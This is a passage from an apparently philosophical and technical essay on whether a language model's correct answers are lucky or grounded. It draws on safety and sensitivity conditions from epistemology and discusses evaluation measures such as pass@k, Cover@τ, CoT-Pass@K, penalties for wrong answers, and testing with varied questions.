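Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a program that detects Covid from X-rays but also mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but in a hospital with many, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that an error counts as near when its probability, given the program's output, is above some threshold. Suppose the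 program reports Covid for everyone with either disease and for nobody else. In a hospital with 200 Covid patients, a patient diagnosed with Covid has about a 0.5% chance of having SARS if there is one SARS patient, and about a 17% chance if there are 40.

This makes safety easier to estimate, but the lottery example suggests that a threshold isn't enough, because a ticket's chance of having won is below any sensible threshold. For an assessor, the threshold is a practical choice, and it should be lower where mistakes do more harm. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe a similar approach to *robustness*, which is how well a model's performance holds up when conditions change. The relevant changes are those people can reasonably expect where they use the model, and the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how serious errors are.

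Vandenburgh shows that nearness can't be measured by how much the input changes. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation is almost the same, but the pixels no longer line up, so the two X-rays may be far apart by a pixel-by-pixel measure. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical, but a lot would have to happen for that swap to occur. The same is true of text. Changing "six" to "five" in the reflection problem alters one word and exposes the model's mistake, while rewording the whole problem can leave the mathematics unchanged.

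In one kind of deliberate attack, researchers changed an image classifier's output by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh argues that the mere possibility of such attacks doesn't make ordinary outputs unsafe, just as you can know that an animal is a zebra even though someone could have disguised a mule. Attacks matter where they are likely, so an assessor should include them when testing a filter for posts on a public social network, where anyone can try to fool it, but may leave them out for a diagnostic program on a well-protected hospital system.

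An assessor can also make the neighbourhood too small. According to Grote and colleagues, Stefan Buijsman (2023) argues that a method needs to be reliable only in a local range of similar circumstances, but that this range must be large enough to ensure that the match between input and output is not accidental. If the assessor follows the question about 1996 with questions about only 1992 and 2004, a model that answers "yes" for every year will pass. The test has to include years such as 1995, for which the correct answer is no, and also 1900 if the model's users might ask about it.

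### Four correct answers compared

Suppose four models each give a correct answer. The first picks at random among four options and happens to choose the right one. The second recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The third, an image classifier, reports that a patient has a disease, but only because a mark in the X-ray's margin shows which scanner took it, and most patients X-rayed on that scanner in the training images were ill. Grote and colleagues mention this kind of mistake, in which a model learns to diagnose disease from annotations at the edges of medical images. The fourth uses long multiplication to work out that 42 × 17 = 714.

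| Correct answer | Safety | Sensitivity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess among four options | Fails. Similar guesses are wrong about three times in four. | Fails. The model could have drawn the same option if it had been wrong. | Fails. The success came from chance. |
| "Canberra", from memory | Passes if the model recalls similar facts correctly. | Depends on whether the model's training is allowed to vary. | Passes for memory, but shows nothing about problem-solving. |
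| A diagnosis from a scanner's mark | Fails if healthy patients could easily use the same scanner. | Fails. The mark would be there even if the patient were healthy. | Fails. The mark explains the success, not skill at finding disease. |
| 714, by long multiplication | Passes. The same steps work for other numbers. | Does not strictly apply, since 42 × 17 could not have been anything else. | Passes. The calculation explains the success. |

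Whether the recalled answer is sensitive depends on whether we let the model's training vary with the facts. If Australia had made Melbourne its permanent capital, books and websites would have said so, and the model would have learned "Melbourne" from them. But if Australia moves its capital next year, the model will still say "Canberra" unless someone retrains it or gives it newer information. Letting the training vary makes sense for a fact that can no longer change, such as the date of a battle. When a fact can change, such as who runs a company, the user needs to know what the already trained model would say if the fact were different.

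The classifier's diagnosis would be safe in a hospital where only very ill patients ever used that scanner. But it would still not be sensitive, and the classifier would have no skill at recognising the disease. Testing the classifier only in that hospital might never reveal the problem.

However, a model can use an irrelevant feature without its answer depending on it. Vandenburgh imagines a program that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and has to report the value of *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. If *x* is 0, *z* is 0. If *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. The program is therefore always right, although *y* affects its calculation. Software that highlights influential inputs could reasonably pick out *y*, just as it might pick out the mark on an X-ray. Such highlighting is a good reason to test what happens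 when the feature changes, but it doesn't show on its own that the answer was lucky.

### Remembering an answer and solving a problem

Suppose a model's training data included a mathematics problem and its correct solution, and the model now gives the answer from memory. This can be a grounded answer to that problem, just as "Canberra" is a grounded answer to a question about Australia's capital. But it is not evidence that the model could have solved the problem or could solve a similar one.

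Philosophers make a related distinction between *local* and *global* reliability. A method is locally reliable about one claim if it usually gets that claim right, and globally reliable if it gets a wide range of claims right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick and Fred Dretske think knowledge needs only local reliability, Colin McGinn thinks it needs only global reliability, and Goldman thinks it needs both. Local reliability is enough for someone who wants the answer to one problem, but examiners generally need global reliability because they set a few problems to find out how someone would do on many others.

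A model is lucky if an exam happens to contain a problem it has memorised. This is evidential luck, like the bank teller's, so it doesn't make the answer itself lucky. But an examiner who concludes from the mark that the model can solve such problems may be wrong, and even if the conclusion is true, the memorised answer is not a good reason to believe it.

Recall can also produce lucky answers. Suppose a model gives the memorised answer to any problem that looks like the original, even when the numbers are different. If it answers the original correctly, it is right only because the examiner did not change the numbers, and it could easily have been wrong. A recalled answer is grounded only if the model distinguishes the problem it remembers from similar ones.

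From the outside, recall can also be hard to tell from an educated guess. Fierro and colleagues describe a study by Eden Biran and colleagues that excluded facts a model could predict even when crucial parts of the question were missing. If a model gives the same birthplace for a scientist after the assessor deletes the scientist's name, it is probably guessing from the rest of the question. This check misses some guesses, because a model can also use the name as a clue, for example by guessing that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome.

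### Whether the model needs beliefs

Philosophers normally apply safety and sensitivity to beliefs, and it is debatable whether language models have any. Fierro and colleagues offer two definitions of belief. Under the simpler one, a model believes a claim if it is much more confident in that claim than in the alternatives. Under the stricter one, the model must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it.

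Fierro and colleagues tried these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model doesn't believe that platypuses are mammals on the stricter definition, and therefore doesn't know it. They also consider a looser account, on which knowledge is true belief that probably leads to other correct and relevant beliefs. On that account the model does know that platypuses are mammals, since mammals almost never lay eggs. The stricter definition seems too strict for people as well, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe.

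Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked whether language models currently know things, and 11% of the philosophers said yes while 54% said no. The computer scientists were more evenly divided, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. More people in both groups thought that language models could know things in theory, at 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists.

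The survey also covered five definitions of knowledge. The one philosophers accepted most often was belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which is close to the idea of success through ability. Among philosophers, 62% accepted this definition, as did 57% of computer scientists. The five definitions didn't include safety or sensitivity, so the survey doesn't show how popular those conditions are.

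An assessor doesn't have to settle any of this, because the conditions can apply to outputs instead of beliefs. Let *M* be the method and *A* the answer it gave:

- Safety: in every near case where *M* gives an answer, the answer is correct.
- Sensitivity: if *A* had been incorrect, *M* would not have given *A*.
- Ability: *A* is correct because *M* is good at answering questions of this kind.

We can apply these conditions to a model's answer without assuming the model has beliefs, just as we can ask whether a thermometer's reading would have been different in a colder room. The only requirement that carries over from belief is that the model must have offered the output as its answer. If someone asks a model to write dialogue for a quiz contestant who guesses wrongly, and the contestant's guess turns out to be correct, the model hasn't answered the quiz question by luck, because it didn't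 offer the guess as its own answer.

### What the user can know

The conditions can also apply to the person who relies on the output. Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The main alternative is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek first proposed for computer simulations. As Grote and colleagues explain it, people are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs. Evidence for this can include formal validation, tests under varied conditions, successful past use and expert judgement.

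Vandenburgh objects that a model can be right most of the time even when its outputs have little to do with the case in question. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time. Similarly, if one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, a court can't hold it responsible for a crash on that basis alone, even though blaming it every time might be right more often than not.

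In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied programs that detect Covid from chest X-rays. The images with and without Covid came from different collections, and Vandenburgh describes a program that learned to use incidental differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Performance got worse when the researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images. A computational reliabilist could also reject this program, since varied testing is one of the safeguards. They would disagree more clearly about a program that uses the same shortcut but works well wherever people use it. Vandenburgh would still say its users don't know its diagnoses are correct.

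An output can be grounded even though the user's belief in it is lucky. Suppose an app store offers ten medical chatbots that look equally good, and only one is reliable. If you happen to install that one, its answer about your medicine may be well grounded, but you could easily have installed another and believed a false answer. Conversely, if a model's answer is right by luck, you can still know that it is right by checking it in a good reference book.

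Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply safety to a doctor who uses an AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is *opaque*, meaning that people can't see how it reaches its predictions, but the doctor has good evidence that it is reliable. Schmidt and colleagues argue that even when a prediction is correct, the doctor doesn't know that it is, because the system might be malfunctioning, the doctor can't check its output, and the stakes are high. They use a version of the safety condition, which they call Safety*, to argue that the doctor's belief could easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective.

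This is similar to Collin's view that luck depends on what might be the case for all the person can tell. It explains why a doctor might reasonably want more than a good track record, but it may rule out too much. Doctors also rely on laboratory machines they couldn't explain, and they usually can't check individual results themselves. Most people would still say a doctor can know a patient's blood sugar level from a laboratory report. One difference is that somebody understands how the laboratory machine works and can tell when it has broken. If that difference is what matters, the doctor's main problem with the system is that nobody would notice a malfunction, and regular checks might solve that even if the system stayed opaque.

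Opacity and high stakes affect how much evidence the doctor needs before relying on the system, but not whether it would have been wrong about similar patients. A hospital deciding whether to use the system therefore has to consider them, while an assessor testing the output can set them aside.

### Causal safety

All these tests depend on which cases count as similar. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh argues that similarity is the wrong basis for the condition. In one version of the sheep example, you mistake a rock for a sheep while a real sheep stands elsewhere in the field. If sheep can't survive outside that field, there may be no similar case in which the sheep is gone. Your belief is then safe but still lucky, like Temp's. In other cases, like Kelp's clock example, people seem to know things even though their beliefs are unsafe.

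Vandenburgh proposes looking at how the evidence came about. Normally, you seem to see a sheep because there is a sheep. Things can go wrong if something else looks like a sheep, or if something prevents you from seeing a sheep that is there. Let *S* mean that there is a sheep, *A* that there appears to be one, *H* that something hides it, and *R* that a rock or something else produces the appearance. Then

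*A* = (*S* and not *H*) or *R*.

*H* and *R* are possible errors. A case is *causally relevant* if every error in it is either likely to happen or did happen in the actual case. A belief is *causally safe* if it is true in every causally relevant case where the person has the same evidence. When you are looking at a rock, *R* has happened, so cases with the rock and no sheep are causally relevant. Your belief is false in those cases, so it isn't causally safe, regardless of where else sheep could live. When you are looking at a real sheep in an ordinary field, *R* hasn't happened and isn't likely, so cases where a rock fools you aren't causally relevant.

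This works well for the model that miscounted the reflections. We keep the miscount, because it actually happened, and vary the rest of the problem. The model then gets many versions wrong, and we don't need to decide whether five moves are "close" to six. But the assessor has to know that the miscount produced the answer, and often can't tell that from the answer alone.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as an error, which raises the generality problem again. If the normal way to identify a leap year is to apply the full Gregorian rule, the model that only divided 1996 by four made an error, despite answering correctly. If dividing by four is the normal method, the model made no error about 1996, and 1900 is an exception that may or may not be likely to come up.

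## What a final-answer score can and cannot show

A model that checks only whether a year is divisible by four gives the same answer as a model that applies the full Gregorian leap-year rule for every year from 1901 to 2099. An outcome grader scores only the answers, so it would give both models full marks on any test limited to those years, even one that covered all 199.

The same holds for any two methods. Let *g*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the correct answer to question *x*, and 0 otherwise. On a test with questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, method *M* scores

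(1/*n*) × [*g*(*x*₁, *M*(*x*₁)) + … + *g*(*x*ₙ, *M*(*x*ₙ))].

A method that is right by luck gets the same score as a grounded one if both give the same answer to every question on the test. Adding questions helps tell them apart only if the lucky method gets some of the new ones wrong.

A random test can easily miss those questions. Of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, dividing by four gives the wrong answer for only six: 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. If an assessor draws 100 years at random, allowing repeats, there is a 47% chance that none of the six comes up. With 400 draws the chance falls to 5%. Even if some of the six do come up, the model would still score about 99%, and the assessor might put its few errors down to random slips. The list of errors is more useful than the score, because every year on it ends in 00.

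### Guessing

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right, so it scores 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. A model that can solve only 20% scores 40%, and half of its correct answers are guesses.

If a model guesses at random on the questions it can't solve, an assessor can estimate from its score how many it solved. With *m* options per question, a model that solves a share *s* of the questions scores *S* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*, so *s* = (*mS* − 1)/(*m* − 1). For a score of 70% with four options, this gives 60%. But the formula doesn't identify which correct answers were guesses, and it overestimates *s* if the model can make educated guesses. If a model solves 60% of the questions and can rule out two wrong options on the rest, it scores 80%, and the formula gives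 73% instead of 60%.

Free-form answers are usually harder to guess. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that solved 60% of these problems and guessed at random on the rest would score 60.04%, and only about one in 1,500 of its correct answers would be a guess.

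However, some free-form questions have few plausible answers. If a question asks how many real solutions an equation has, the answer is probably a small number. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems that weren't multiple-choice but had only 30 different answers between them. If the same model guessed blindly among those 30 when it didn't know the answer, about one in 46 of its correct answers would be a guess.

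### Repeated attempts

Researchers often let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. They call the resulting score *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being correct, then for one problem

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the correct answer, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 10% in 10 independent attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99.9% in 1,000. These figures are the same whether the 1% is the chance of finding a sound solution or of hitting the right number by luck.

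Pass@*k* is a sensible measure when something, such as a program that checks formal proofs, can pick out the successful attempt. But researchers also use it to measure which problems a model can solve at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models on 256 attempts per problem. If one of the 256 is correct, the problem counts as fully solved at *k* = 256, and the estimate for *k* = 64 is 25%. A single lucky answer can therefore raise pass@*k* a lot, which is one reason to read it together with the single-attempt success rate, as that paper does.

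The problem is worst for multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@*k* comparisons for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, reasoning that more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer by luck. The limit helps, but a model with a 1% chance of a lucky correct answer on each attempt still has about a 28% chance of getting at least one in 32 attempts.

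Dragoi and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8,192 attempts at each of a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. The model solved every problem at least once. This is weak evidence of ability, because random guessing among the 30 answers has a 97% chance of solving a given problem within 100 attempts.

They propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion *τ* of its attempts. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both average 50% on a single attempt. On pass@10, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%. But if a problem counts only when at least 80% of attempts are correct, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

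Pass@*k* is an average of Cover@*τ* over all values of *τ*, weighted by *k*(1 − *τ*)^(*k* − 1). With one attempt, all values of *τ* count equally. With 100 attempts, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of *τ* below 5%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model is ever right.

The choice of measure can greatly change a model's score. Across five kinds of mathematics task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in at least a fifth of attempts on 14.9% of problems, but in at least four fifths of attempts on only 1.1%. After further training with RLVR, the best version reached 33.6% and 23.3% on the same two measures.

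Cover@*τ* is good at exposing random guesses, but it measures consistency, and a bad method can produce the same answer every time. For example, a model that always divides by four will be right about 1996 on every attempt.

### Counting only sound solutions

Pass@*k* has been central to a debate about what RLVR does. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models outperformed their *base models*, the versions before this training, on a single attempt, but the base models caught up over many attempts. They suggested that the base models already contained all the correct reasoning and that training only made it quicker to find.

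Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) thought many of the base models' late successes might be lucky. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct, with another model judging the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

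The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@*k* and sometimes overtook it, but it stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger for 2025, perhaps because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

The base model's answer to one AIME problem shows what the stricter measure excludes. A rhombus ABCD has its corners on the curve *x*²/20 − *y*²/24 = 1, and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which isn't given. It then placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the curve instead of at the origin. It still got the correct answer, 480.

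The two mistakes cancel. A square with its corners on this curve has a BD² of 960, and misplacing the point halves that to 480, the correct answer. The mistakes cancel for every curve *x*²/*a*² − *y*²/*b*² = 1 on which such a rhombus exists, because the correct answer and the model's working both give 4*a*²*b*²/(*b*² − *a*²). Replacing 20 and 24 with other numbers would therefore never reveal the mistakes. But if the question had asked for BD² when ABCD is a square, the same working would have given 480 instead of 960. CoT-Pass@K rejects the solution because it is unsound. Whether the answer also counts as lucky depends on whether questions about squares belong in its neighbourhood.

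The judge's mistakes could affect the comparison in either direction. If it accepted some bad solutions, the true gap would probably be larger, because a base model with 1,024 attempts would have many chances to benefit. If it wrongly rejected good solutions from the base model, the true gap would be smaller. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some problems where the base model had a few correct answers but no solution the judge accepted, and they agreed with the judge about the critical errors.

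The result doesn't hold everywhere. On two easier problem sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could reach sound solutions with enough attempts, and on a set with many physics questions the training didn't improve results. When the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, further RLVR in mathematics made little difference at large *k*, even on CoT-Pass@K. So the AIME results are good evidence that luck can hide a real difference between models, but they don't show what RLVR does in general.

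For programming problems, Wen and colleagues use ordinary pass@*k*, because a program has to pass tests and is much harder to guess than a number. That is reasonable if the tests are thorough.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared pass@*N* (the same measure as pass@*k*) with *best-of-N*, in which a scoring model picks one of the *N* solutions and only that one counts. On 90 AIME problems, pass@*N* gave many more correct answers, but human checkers found that a much larger share of them came with unsound solutions. With those removed, the advantage over best-of-*N* was much smaller.

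Unsound solutions remained common as *N* grew, and they made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder tests. Some of them may not have been lucky, because the checkers also rejected solutions that skipped essential steps, and a model may have a dependable way of reaching an answer that it doesn't write out. The models were older and didn't produce long chains of thought, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

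### Penalties for wrong answers

Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose taking marks off for wrong answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

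*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score from answering is greater than zero only if the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the assessor sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75%, and 9 points gives 90%.

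With no penalty for wrong answers, the earlier model that can solve 60% of four-option questions scores 70% if it guesses on the rest and 60% if it doesn't. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing lowers its average to 0.4 points per question, while answering "I don't know" keeps it at 0.6.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, they tried having a model answer twice and say "I don't know" if its answers disagreed. This lowered the ordinary score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42. But when the instructions offered an equivalent reward for saying "I don't know", its score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double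 check, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is a good way to discourage guessing if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right, but it doesn't discourage a model from confidently using a bad method. For years from 1600 to 2399, dividing by four gives the right answer 99.25% of the time. Under a 9-point penalty, a model that had this figure, but couldn't identify the exceptions, would still get its best expected score by answering every question. Answering "I don't know" would score better only if the penalty exceeded 132 points, and the model would then have to give that answer for 1996 as well as 1900. Answering twice doesn't help either, because dividing by four gives the same result both times.

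### The case for grading only answers

A method that is right by luck gives wrong answers in similar cases, so a test with enough of those cases will expose it without anyone reading its reasoning. This is the best argument for outcome grading. If an assessor draws test questions at random from the similar cases that matter, the score directly estimates how often the method fails on them.

As Grote and colleagues explain, the success rate on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future questions from the same source. The estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. A model that is right 90% of the time will score between 88% and 92% on about 95% of tests with 1,000 questions, and between 89.4% and 90.6% on about 95% of tests with 10,000.

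The questions have to be ones that developers haven't used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 questions. The best score will be nearly 92% on average, even though no version is better than the others. The developer needs a new set of questions to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy.

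Reliabilists hold that reliability justifies a belief, so they can argue that a high score on a good test is evidence of what matters. A model's written reasoning is less direct evidence, because the model may have reached its answer another way and whoever checks the reasoning can make mistakes. People often rely on results without an explanation, as doctors did when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

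This defence works when someone will use a model for many similar questions and each mistake does about the same harm. A company that sorts a million customer emails a year needs to know how many will go to the wrong department. If the error rate is 2%, 20,000 will, whether the model guessed or followed a bad rule. The company has little reason to care which correctly sorted emails were lucky.

### One important answer

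An average score is much less informative about a particular answer. If 2% of the patients in a test have kidney failure, the earlier model that recommends the standard adult dose to everyone scores 98%, but its answer is wrong for every patient with kidney failure.

A reliabilist can reply that the relevant score is the one for similar patients. That is right, and a hospital should report results for such groups separately. But a test with 1,000 patients would include only about 20 with kidney failure. A model that gives correct answers for 90% of such patients would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. If the hospital also matched patients by age and other medicines, it might find none in the test.

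Ruling out rare errors also takes a very large test. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than once in 10,000 questions, an assessor needs to see it answer about 30,000 random questions without an error. When one mistake could kill someone, it may be more practical to find out how the model reached its answer, or to check the answer independently.

### A change in the questions

The statistical guarantee also depends on future questions coming from the same source as the test. If the hospital moves the dosing model to a ward where 30% of patients have kidney failure, the model's accuracy falls from 98% to 70%. An assessor who has separate results for patients with and without kidney failure can predict this drop by weighting each result by that group's share of the new ward.

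That correction isn't possible for kinds of questions the test didn't contain. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid. As the virus mutated, many of its early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had it. Using a model can change the conditions too, as when a government bases its policy on a model's forecast of an epidemic.

Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that people who rely on a test score are themselves predicting that the new setting will resemble the test. Statistical theory can't justify this prediction, because it assumes the same kind of resemblance. Arguing that such predictions have usually worked before would also be circular.

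Their alternative, which draws on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to justify a method as the best available rather than as reliable. Schurz studied a strategy that combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. With *m* methods and *n* rounds of prediction, its success rate is at most 1.78√(ln *m*/*n*) below the best single method's. For ten methods, that is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than 1 point after 100,000. This bound holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past. But the best method will still fail on a new kind of question if every method does.

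Grading a model's reasoning involves the same circularity as grading its outcomes, because someone who approves a model for its sound reasoning also assumes that it will reason the same way tomorrow. But knowing the method can help an assessor predict where a change in the questions will lead to wrong answers. Anyone who learns that a model identifies leap years only by dividing by four can work out that it will be wrong about 2100, even if every test question was about the past hundred years.

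## Varying the question to test for safety

An assessor can test whether an answer is safe by giving similar questions to the same method and seeing how often it gets them wrong. To keep the method fixed, the assessor uses the same model version, instructions, tools and temperature each time. The assessor writes the similar questions, works out their correct answers without the model's help, and records the model's errors, giving more weight to errors on questions that could more easily have come up in place of the original.

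The record should keep wrong answers apart from refusals and "I don't know". It should also list the questions that produced the errors, since they may have something in common, as the leap-year errors did.

### Crossing out the sixes

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number. The result, 1/4, is correct, but the same method turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong.

We can work out exactly how often the trick succeeds. Take every fraction smaller than 1 in which the numerator's last digit is also the denominator's first digit, using only the digits 1 to 9. There are 360 of them. If the numerator has digits *a* and *b* and the denominator has digits *b* and *c*, the fraction is (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), and crossing out *b* leaves *a*/*c*. These are equal only when

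*c* = 10*ab*/(9*a* + *b*).

This holds for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so the trick fails on the other 356.

A grader whose only question is 16/64 can't detect the problem. But if the grader adds another of these fractions at random, the trick has a 99.2% chance of getting it wrong. Very close variants work just as well. The trick fails on all 20 of the fractions that differ from 16/64 in only one of the three digits *a*, *b* and *c*.

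Badly chosen variants could still fail to expose a model that simplifies fractions by crossing out shared digits. The fractions 166/664 and 1666/6664 both equal 1/4, and crossing out all the sixes gives 1/4, so an assessor who made variants by adding sixes would never see an error. An assessor who took examples from a book of mathematical curiosities might pick 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, and the model would get them all right. It is safer to define the neighbourhood first and then draw variants from it at random.

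### Asking again, rewording, and changing the numbers

The simplest variation is to ask the same question again. If the model is guessing, its answers will usually differ between attempts. But a model that crosses out the sixes in 16/64 will answer 1/4 every time, because repeating the question changes only the random draws. An answer can therefore be stable across repeats yet unsafe, because the method that produced it fails on a similar question.

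Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, a problem about how long someone spends writing to pen pals. When the model had to solve it by writing and running code one step at a time, it answered 6 hours on all eight attempts, but the correct answer is 3 hours.

Rewording a question or reordering its parts keeps the correct answer the same, and can reveal that a model depends on particular phrases, for example because it recognises a problem from its training data. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing the order of independent premises lowered accuracy on deductive reasoning by more than 30%. But rewording "simplify 16/64" as "write 16/64 in its lowest terms" does not help expose the digit trick.

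Changing the numbers in a question usually changes the correct answer but leaves a sound method working. It exposes memorised answers and tricks that work only by numerical coincidence. Changing the names is a weaker test because names don't affect the calculation. Even new numbers can fail to expose a lucky method, as in the rhombus problem, where two mistakes cancelled whatever numbers the question used. Some edits go further and make the original answer false or require a different method, and these are better suited to testing sensitivity.

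The original question is worth repeating even when the main test uses new numbers. If a model gets the variants right 90% of the time and also gets the original right on 90% of repeated attempts, it probably makes random slips on all of them. If it instead gets the original right every time, something about that question is helping it.

### How many variants to use

Suppose a method is wrong on a share *e* of its neighbourhood. The chance that it makes no errors on *n* variants drawn independently at random is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

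*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If an assessor sees no errors in *n* variants, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, the assessor would see no errors less than 5% of the time. The exact limit is 26% after 10 variants, 9.5% after 30, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300.

Exposing a very bad method therefore takes far fewer variants than showing that a method is good. One or two variants will almost certainly reveal the digit trick, but catching the divide-by-four rule for leap years takes about 400.

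The usual formula for error bars is misleading here. It gives a margin of ±1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) around an observed success rate *p* over *n* variants. If a model gets 20 out of 20 variants right, *p* is 1 and the margin is zero, even though its error rate could be as high as 14%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend other methods that are also easy to use.

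The variants also have to be independent for the conclusion the assessor wants to draw. Fifty random versions of one problem are a fair sample of that problem's neighbourhood. But they are not 50 separate pieces of evidence about word problems in general, because a model that misunderstands the problem may get all 50 wrong. If there are *N* questions in groups of *m* versions, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

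*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With 100 problems, 50 versions of each, and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions are worth about 196.

### Whether one error is enough

Under Sosa's and Williamson's versions of safety, a single wrong answer in a close case makes the original answer unsafe. An assessor can apply this standard by failing any method that gets a close variant of the question wrong.

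But the result then depends heavily on how many variants the assessor tries. Suppose a model uses a sound method but has a 1% chance of a random slip on each question. It has a 5% chance of at least one error in 5 variants and a 63% chance in 100, and with enough variants nearly every model would fail.

Pritchard's graded version avoids some of this. An assessor could follow it by dividing the variants into an inner group, where no errors are acceptable, and an outer group, where a few are. For a payroll department, the inner group might be the years from 1990 to 2040, and the outer group the other years from 1850 to 2150. Dividing by four would pass, because it makes no errors in the inner group and only two in the 250 years of the outer group. A genealogist would put 1900 in the inner group, so the same method would fail.

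The weighted average of the errors is Σ*wᵢxᵢ*/Σ*wᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is 1 when the model gets variant *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the variant's weight. This is a useful summary, but enough correct answers on distant variants could hide an error on a very close one, so the assessor should report the inner group separately.

Neither standard handles random slips well, because Pritchard's also allows no errors in the inner group. In practice, the assessor has to allow a small error rate there too.

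### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems that researchers once used widely to test language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring amounts to divide evenly. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models, along with eight worked examples of other problems.

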